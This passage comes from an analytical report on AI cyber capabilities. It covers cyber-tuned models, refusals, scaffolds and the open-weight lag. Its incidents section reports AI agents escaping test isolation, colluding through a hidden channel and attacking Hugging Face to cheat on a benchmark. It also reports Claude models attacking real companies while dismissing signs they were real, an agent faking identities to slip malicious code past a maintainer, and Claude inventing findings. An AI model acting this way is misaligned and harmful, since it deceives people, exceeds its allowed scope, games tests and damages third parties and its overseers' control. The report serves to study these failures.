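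From the start, OpenAI has described its tuned models as having fewer restrictions as well as extra training. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker launches special version that is better at hacking* (2026) quotes its description of GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April, as fine-tuned for extra cyber capabilities and "with fewer capability restrictions". In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of a tuned version of GPT-5.5. Security teams already had access to the general model through an existing programme.

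OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a tuned version of Astra, on 5 November. It was the company's fourth cyber model of the year, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern about what attackers might do with it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the training also aimed to keep the model within the scope that researchers set. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easy but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber went outside that scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

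Astra has at least three different deployed behaviours. OpenAI notes that the cyber results it published for Astra reflect the more permissive Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can also refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk.

Google gave Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber extra tuning and looser cyber safeguards, and offers it only to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) describes it and the general 3.8 Flash as two variants of one underlying model. Google says that cybersecurity training helped improve the underlying model's coding and reasoning. The general variant has therefore had some security training too, so comparing the two would measure only what the last stage of tuning added.

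| Product | Extra security training | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Some, in the shared core | Public, with standard safeguards |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Yes, with priority to defence | Vetted defenders, with looser safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | Not a tuned cyber model | Public, with filters and trained refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | Same model as the default | Approved defenders, with safeguards adapted to their work |
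| GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes | Vetted defenders, with fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes, including training to stay in scope | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

Anthropic also controls access by tier. In October it folded Project Glasswing into a verification programme with three levels.

### General models and their tuned versions on the same tests

The clearest evidence on tuning comes from testing a general model and the cyber version built from it on the same tasks. OpenAI has published several such comparisons. The GPT-5.5 figures below come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the ExploitGym scores for the two later cyber models come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

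| Models | Test | General | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| | Finding zero-days and judging their severity | Worse | Better |
| | Finding flaws and writing reports | Better | Worse |
| | ExploitBench, 300 turns | Better | Worse |
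| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| | Irregular's tests | Broadly comparable | Stronger on long tasks |

Tuning raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.6 points on ExploitGym and by much less on CyberGym. One reason may be that CyberGym was nearly saturated. Another may be refusals, since a model is more likely to decline to build an exploit than to reproduce a crash. If the untuned GPT-5.5 still declined some ExploitGym tasks, part of the gain there came from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

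The GPT-5.6 results are mixed. The ExploitGym scores come from separate announcements, and the 1.8-point gap could easily be chance, because two equally good models would often differ by that much on 869 tasks. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points for report writing because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed, so that result may have little to do with its ability to find flaws. On ExploitBench, Sol used its tokens more efficiently. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns, which suggests the usual limit had stopped the tuned model before it finished.

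Astra's 6.1-point gain on ExploitGym is probably not due to chance, provided OpenAI ran both models under the same conditions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. According to Riley, Irregular saw a smaller difference, with GPT-6 Cyber clearly ahead only on long, multi-step tasks, and neither model got past fully hardened targets.

The most striking figures for GPT-6 Cyber are less useful for measuring the effect of tuning. Bot Mutiny reports that it reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 exploits with the same research scaffold. Sol is from the previous generation, so the nearly sixfold increase reflects both Astra's general progress and the effect of tuning. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. The rating is good evidence that the flaws matter, but we can't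 tell how much tuning contributed to finding them without the same search by Astra.

Google's launch results for Gemini 3.8 Flash contain no cyber score for the general version. They do include both the general and Cyber versions in a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the general version and 6.0% against the Cyber version, but this test measures the models' resistance to attack, not their ability to carry out attacks.

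The closest cyber comparison is with an older general model. On Google's internal test of finding vulnerabilities in code written in 20 programming languages, 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 71.0% and the general 3.7 Flash scored 58.9%. Google did not publish a score for the general 3.8 Flash, so the effect of tuning can't be separated from the effect of the newer underlying model.

### Refusals that look like inability

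Evaluators who test only the public version of a model can underestimate its danger if they miss skill that tuning would add or mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

The second mistake could be large, as Sol's results show. With Daybreak Blue access, Sol completed 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests, which included developing exploit chains. Yet with the same access, it did better than its tuned version on ExploitBench, a demanding test of exploit development. The 2.0% figure alone would have suggested that Sol could hardly do this work.

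Suppose a model refuses a fraction *r* of the tasks in a test and solves a fraction *c* of those it attempts. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score is

(1 − *r*)*c*.

A score of 30% could come from a model that attempts every task and solves 30% of them, or from one that refuses 40% and solves half of the rest. If the developer removed the second model's refusals and it also solved half of the tasks it used to refuse, its score would rise to 50%. That would look like a large benefit from tuning, although the model had learned nothing about security.

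Testers also differ in how they score refusals. The RangeBench study counted them as failures, while the AgentCyberRange study left refused runs out of Claude Opus 4.7's average. Leaving them out is better for estimating ability, but it can overstate ability if the model mostly refuses the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier.

A developer could separate skill from willingness by testing three versions of a model: the public one, one with its filters and trained refusals removed but no extra skill training, and the tuned one. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the filters and refusals, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the extra training. Blue access is only a partial substitute for the second version, because the model keeps its trained refusals.

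Customers can't easily separate the effects of better reasoning and fewer refusals either. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish jobs that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Atkinson credited more accurate reasoning about exploits but also said that fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum.

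The skill that tuning adds has not yet changed any of OpenAI's danger ratings. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately and rated it High, the same as Sol, because its improvement on specialised tasks was not enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. But a gain as large as GPT-5.5-Cyber's on ExploitGym could move a general model from just below a threshold to above it. A developer that tests only the general version and then releases a tuned one is assuming that tuning has little effect.

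### Does capability belong to the model?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that crediting a score to a model is a more basic mistake, because offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test protocol together. They conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient, and that someone must also assess the complete system.

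Their main experiment used a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. Several copies of the model searched the program inside a scaffold that also contained rules for spotting suspicious code, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs. The whole system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

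Riegler and colleagues then removed the rules, the handwritten inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. Without them, the same model triggered none of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two and correctly named the type for only one.

| Configuration | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts, judged by the lines it pointed to | 2 of 9 |
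| Model without the handcrafted parts, judged by crashes | 0 of 9 |

The perfect score means little by itself, because Riegler and colleagues had improved the scaffold over five versions while testing it on these same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% only because it read the answers from comments in the code. They accept that the score is limited evidence and base their argument on the gap between the configurations.

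That gap shows that a scaffold can account for nearly all of a system's score when the model is weak. Another component also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code, so the system might have scored nine without any language model. Reporting that a 1.2-billion-parameter model had found every flaw would have been badly misleading. Riegler and colleagues never varied the size of the model, so the experiment can't show how much a scaffold contributes to the score of a model like Astra, and they don't claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

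Other evidence supports their view for stronger models. They cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. In the AgentFlow paper's comparison, one model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. Changing the scaffold also made a large difference to GPT-5's score in the university penetration test by Lin and colleagues.

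The test protocol can matter as much. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of ExploitGym when Wang and colleagues ran it, but Neowin reports 26% for the same model. OpenAI moved to a new version of ExploitGym between announcing GPT-5.5-Cyber, with a published score of 39.5%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, with 32.1%. OpenAI says the newer model does better on ExploitGym, but anyone who compared the published scores without knowing about the version change would conclude that it does worse.

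Riegler and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of safeguards. They made 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as complying in 40% of attempts, but a person who read those answers found nothing that would help someone cause harm. The judge had misclassified well-organised refusals as compliance. Human review lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 60.9% to 45.8%. Only one person reviewed the answers, but three automated graders using a stricter published scale also found a large gap between the models.

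How much a scaffold adds to a score can depend on the model, so the score may not divide into a model's share and a scaffold's share. Google's early scaffold, Naptime, greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score but hardly changed Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Testers can measure the effect of changing one part while holding the rest fixed, and a score is easier to interpret if they publish a few of these comparisons with it.

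This also bears on whether restricting strong models achieves anything. One objection to Riegler and colleagues is that good scaffolds take expertise to build, so ordinary attackers without a frontier model would have little capability. They reply that the states and organised criminals that policy mainly targets have the expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it is published. They are right about availability, but the Naptime results suggest that a published scaffold helps much less with a weak model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also performed very differently on ExploitBench under the same conditions. Restricting the strongest models therefore still withholds capability that scaffolds haven't been shown to replace.

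A dispute in June 2026 showed the practical problems caused by not having an agreed measure. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because the models' safeguards could be bypassed, and lifted the order on 30 June after government researchers tested those safeguards. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It later proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a bypass scores 0 if publicly available tools can do the same job about as easily.

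Riegler and colleagues want anyone who assembles a system to be required to assess it before others rely on its results. European rules don't clearly cover these people. Under guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses no training compute.

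### Worst-case tuning

A developer's own test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may find a better scaffold or train it further. If the model is closed, the developer can at least monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if necessary. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do neither, so it needs to know beforehand what the model could do after an attacker modified it.

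Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber, then tested it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High capability level in both areas. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

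OpenAI was right to test a deliberately tuned version, because attackers can train the released weights further. Its specialists probably also knew more about training the model than most attackers would. Their result is still an estimate, not an upper limit, since later training methods and scaffolds might get more out of the same weights. It also applies to only one model, which is now well behind the frontier, so it is no reason to feel reassured about the open-weight models of late 2026.

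Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good candidate for a new study of this kind. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before publishing its weights. This differs from teaching a model to refuse, because an ability that is really gone can't be unlocked, though it might be possible to train it back in. AISI's tests of the model as Moonshot offered it can't show how much skill tuning would restore, or at what cost. With roughly three trillion parameters, the model would be expensive to retrain, but a state or a well-funded company could probably afford it.

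### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their releases. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

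The lower figure comes from 70 of AISI's narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four difficulty levels. The higher figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a frontier model in cyber.

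AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and concluded that the gap had broadly held. The model came out four months after Claude Mythos 5 and matched it on three ranges.

The gap can look much wider on a different test. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the earlier Kimi K3 did not exploit any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, while the most capable cyber models did so with an average of 20. An open-weight model may be a few months behind at solving puzzles and further behind at building difficult exploits, which a single estimate in months does not show.

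AISI also did no special elicitation for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. These models are cheap, so an attacker can make up for some of their weakness with more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The same money would pay for about 45 attempts with DeepSeek, which helps only if the model has some chance of success at the task.

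The lag matters because safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, monitor accounts, ban users and fix weaknesses in its safeguards. None of these controls work on a copy running on someone else's computer. Refusal training is part of the weights, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's tests, refusals were rare even without such changes. OpenAI and Google can use Daybreak and Fairwind to decide who gets permissive access to their models, but anyone with a suitable open-weight model can have the same freedom without applying.

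Defenders with access to closed models can use the lag to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. If the same lag held for Astra, released in September 2026, comparable open-weight models would appear between January and April 2027, though this is an extrapolation and not AISI's forecast. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

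### How long a specialised model stays ahead

If general models improve fast enough, tuning may matter less than it seems. An assessor could argue that a tuned model only shows what the next general model will be able to do without tuning.

On some published tests, general models have outscored models tuned for cyber work. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August 2026 and released Astra on 3 September. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, ten points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the tuned model's lead lasted less than four weeks. In Google's test with 20 programming languages, the general Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 58.9%, compared with 46.6% for the older 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind also reports that its general Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, compared with 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. That comparison is less reliable because OpenAI used its own version of the test and Google may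 have run Carbon under different conditions.

Newer general models do not always overtake older models tuned for cyber work. In the CyberGym results that Zeeb reports, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, slightly above the 83.6% of the newer general model GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-bench Pro, however, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%, far below the 85.4% that Astra later reached.

A tuned model can still matter to an assessment after a newer general model overtakes it. Developers can tune the newer model too, as OpenAI did with Astra, and the tuned version may again be stronger than the one the public can test. Tuning can also make a small model good enough to replace a much more expensive one. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber fixed 47.2% of the flaws in a patching test, almost the same as a leading frontier model's 47.8%, at roughly a third of the cost per attempt. If an attacker could find flaws at the same savings,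 they could search about three times as much code for the same money, even if a newer general model had a higher score.

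## Attacks and test incidents on live systems

Most of the attacks described so far took place on systems that testers had set up or had permission to attack. Since 2025, AI models have also broken into organisations that had not given permission. In some cases people were misusing the models, and in others a model reached real systems during a cyber test. These events are evidence on whether the abilities measured in tests carry over to real-world attacks.

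### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

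Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

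The estimate is based on the pace and volume of requests, so it measures Claude's share of the activity rather than its share of the difficult work. Ten minutes spent rejecting a bad plan can matter more than hours of scanning. The campaign also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much uplift Claude gave the attackers. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly.

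Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Two months after Anthropic detected the campaign, Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of Google's end-to-end challenges. The two results involve different models and measure different things. Google's model worked alone towards a fixed goal, whereas the spies using Claude could correct its mistakes, give up on difficult targets and benefit from any intrusion that worked.

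### Misuse in 2026

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes what Google called the first confirmed case of criminals doing this. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google thinks their own errors probably hindered them. The case is good evidence that AI helped criminals build an exploit, but not that AI helped them break into any system.

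Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and the Malpedia catalogue links 37 numbered groups to it. These are groups Anthropic identified, not successful attacks, and their number depends partly on how hard the company looked for them.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite a November 2025 analysis to argue that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into organisations with sound basic security. This description fits the espionage campaign better than the case Google reported in May 2026, because installing every available update doesn't protect against a zero-day.

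### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious known test incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get online. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find ways to pass the test.

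According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and some credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to an earlier OpenAI statement (2026), the agents also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

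METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The report attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what one agent running a public model could do, but it does suggest that testing agents one at a time can underestimate what hundreds can do together.

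OpenAI concluded that impossible tasks were a major cause. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI also blamed a tendency to cheat that training had reinforced, and gaps in its monitoring. The monitoring it used elsewhere was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

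Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had so much material that they used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. They did not examine how far the intrusion went, so the public account of the damage comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Both companies have a reputation to protect, although OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped it check its findings.

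OpenAI argues the incident confirms that the abilities measured in cyber tests carry over to real settings. The evidence for this is good, since Hugging Face was a working company with its own security team, nobody had planted a route into it, and the agents found zero-days without access to the source code.

The incident also provides evidence about detection, which most cyber ranges don't test. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, but by then the agents had spent a weekend spreading through several of its clusters. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

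### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

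| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Maintained that it was in a simulation and continued |
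| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found that the models in the three incidents it reported in July had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had not exploited complex vulnerabilities. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of advanced skill, but better evidence of how exposed some real organisations are. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

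Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, by discounting evidence that the targets were real, and acted recklessly, by risking harm to complete a narrow task.

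The September analysis is more convincing because it tested the models' behavior as well as considering the reasons they gave. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model's run, that model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped in the original run by chance, which weakens Anthropic's earlier suggestion that newer models were responding better.

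Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing AI as "going rogue" because the phrase draws attention away from the people who disabled safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They wrote about the OpenAI incident, but the point also applies to Anthropic's incidents, since a closed connection would have prevented all four. Anthropic's later experiments show that the harm also depends on how a model responds to clues that an attack is unauthorised. Opus 4.7, for instance, attacked much less often when the researchers added such clues.

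### AISI's incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions outside the permitted scope across 10 runs.

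In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

This incident is rare evidence of how a model behaves when it has the chance to deceive ordinary people, because simulated networks mostly don't include any. The agent attempted a fairly elaborate deception without being told to deceive anyone, and the attempt failed. One failed attempt is not enough to estimate how often such deception would work, particularly against less careful maintainers.

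Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The true difference between the models could therefore be much smaller or larger than the difference between these percentages.

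AISI concluded that the agents were trying to finish their assigned task. Errors in some prompts had made the task seem impossible within the permitted scope, but agents also went outside that scope in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI is still investigating to what extent the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

### Meta and Google

In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also cites a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the affected company's internal systems. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Meta had not confirmed that claim or published a full account.

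Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests. They apparently took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). In one case Gemini guessed a password, and in the other two it found credentials that were already public (Free Press Journal, *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July and decided that it did not need to disclose them publicly (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It confirmed them in September after a newspaper had found out.

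Anthropic, Meta and Google therefore all had incidents in tests by the same company, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds an OpenAI incident, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop, Irregular has acknowledged that it unintentionally made internet access available. The number of developers affected partly reflects how many used Irregular, so the cases are not independent evidence that models tend to break out of tests.

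The mistake could also have affected test scores. When Opus 4.7 attacked a real company instead of the intended target, failing the task would not show that it lacked the skill to solve it.

### Why no success rate follows

A single well-documented break-in is enough to show that models can attack real targets as well as artificial ones. Estimating how often they would succeed requires a count of serious attempts, which the incidents don't provide.

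Anthropic's first review comes closest to giving a success rate for attacks on real companies. The three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but in most of the other runs the agents never tried to attack a real company, so those runs don't count as failed attacks. The research model scanned 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but scanning a system takes far less effort than seriously trying to break in, so 9,000 is no better as a denominator.

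News reports of two hacking campaigns might look the same even if their success rates were very different. Suppose two attackers each break into five companies. If the first made 30 determined attempts, the success rate is 17%. If the second first checked 5,000 companies and chose the five with the weakest passwords, the rate is 0.1% and mostly measures how common weak passwords are.

Missing cases can bias the evidence in either direction. Companies have little reason to publicise failed attacks, which makes models look more successful than they are. But victims may never notice a successful attack, and Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. An attacker running an open-weight model privately might leave no record with any developer.

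Testers can estimate how often a model misbehaves by recreating an incident under controlled conditions. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates measure misbehaviour, not successful intrusion. The setting was also artificial, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that it was simulated.

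### Changes to isolation

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the isolation before every test, tell the model what is off limits, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor runs live. OpenAI has also tightened its isolation and monitoring, and AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access. These controls should make accidents less likely, but they also make the tests somewhat less realistic.

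## Why good scores on short tasks did not carry over to the hardest tests

By late 2025 the best models solved most short cyber tasks but failed realistic attacks that ran from start to finish. Within a year, two versions of Astra were taking over a simulated network much better protected than the ones where earlier models had failed. The original gap came partly from weaknesses in the models and partly from how testers measured them. The difference matters for judging danger because the next model may not have the same weakness, while a measurement error means the earlier judgement was wrong.

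### Failures add up

A long attack gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the model has the same chance *q* of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model then finishes with probability *q*^*n*.

| Success at each step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 92% | 82% | 52% |
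| 99% | 96% | 90% | 72% |

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps. A model with 95% success per step and one with 99% would both look excellent on short tasks, but the second would complete all 32 steps almost four times as often.

The same formula can convert a completion rate into a success rate per step. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which implies a success rate of about 96% on each of the 32 steps (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963). Its newer version finished in 6 of 10, which implies about 98%. A modest improvement at each step could therefore have doubled the number of complete attacks, which helps explain why progress on long tests can look sudden.

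The formula is less accurate at predicting how far the unfinished runs got. At 96.3% per step, they should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's unfinished runs averaged 17 or 18. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If its success rate were the same at every step, that average would imply a full completion in about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. Both results suggest that the attack has a few hard steps fairly late, where most runs stop, though ten runs per model are too few to be sure.

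Steps also depend on each other. In the RangeBench tests, Kimi-K3 captured the first machine in 73.8% of attempts when it had full information. If it had captured each machine independently at that rate, it would have captured all three in 40% of attempts, but it did so in 55.7%. The other three models also captured all three more often than they would have if the steps were independent. Either the later machines were easier or an attempt that started well tended to continue well.

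A high average score can hide a weak skill that a long attack needs. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A newer model can therefore score higher on average and still fail a long attack because it got worse at one necessary step.

The formula's biggest flaw is that it ends the attempt at the first failure, whereas agents can usually try again. Suppose a model succeeds at a step only 70% of the time but detects its failures and can try up to three times. Its chance of getting through the step is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and it completes 32 such steps about 42% of the time. With only one try per step, it would complete them about once in 90,000 attempts. Accumulated failures are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for models that can't detect them or can't retry.

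### Finding the right lead

The player in a capture-the-flag task knows without being told that the program has an exploitable flaw and that the solution is short enough to make a reasonable puzzle. Ghanem pointed out in February 2025 that these tasks also tend to have few serious false leads and need little reconnaissance, often because every machine can reach every other.

AgentCyberRange, the Fudan University test suite, provides direct evidence of how much the search for vulnerable pages matters. Liu and colleagues counted how many interactions with a web application an agent needed to reach each vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away but only 11% of those six away. Telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised their success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. Also telling them the type of flaw helped less, and less consistently.

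Several agents gained little from hints about the layout of an internal network because they still had to work out which machine to attack, how to reach it and how to combine the steps. They gained more when the researchers named specific weaknesses.

However, search can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 still missed two-thirds of the web flaws when the most detailed hints gave their location and type. It must have lacked the skill to exploit many of them, or failed to apply that skill within the limits of the test.

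The size of the search also depends on how quickly a model detects a dead end. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with four plausible leads, only one of which is right. If the model can't detect a wrong choice until the end, it may have to try 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. If it can detect each wrong choice before moving on, it needs at most 4 × 5, or 20, tries.

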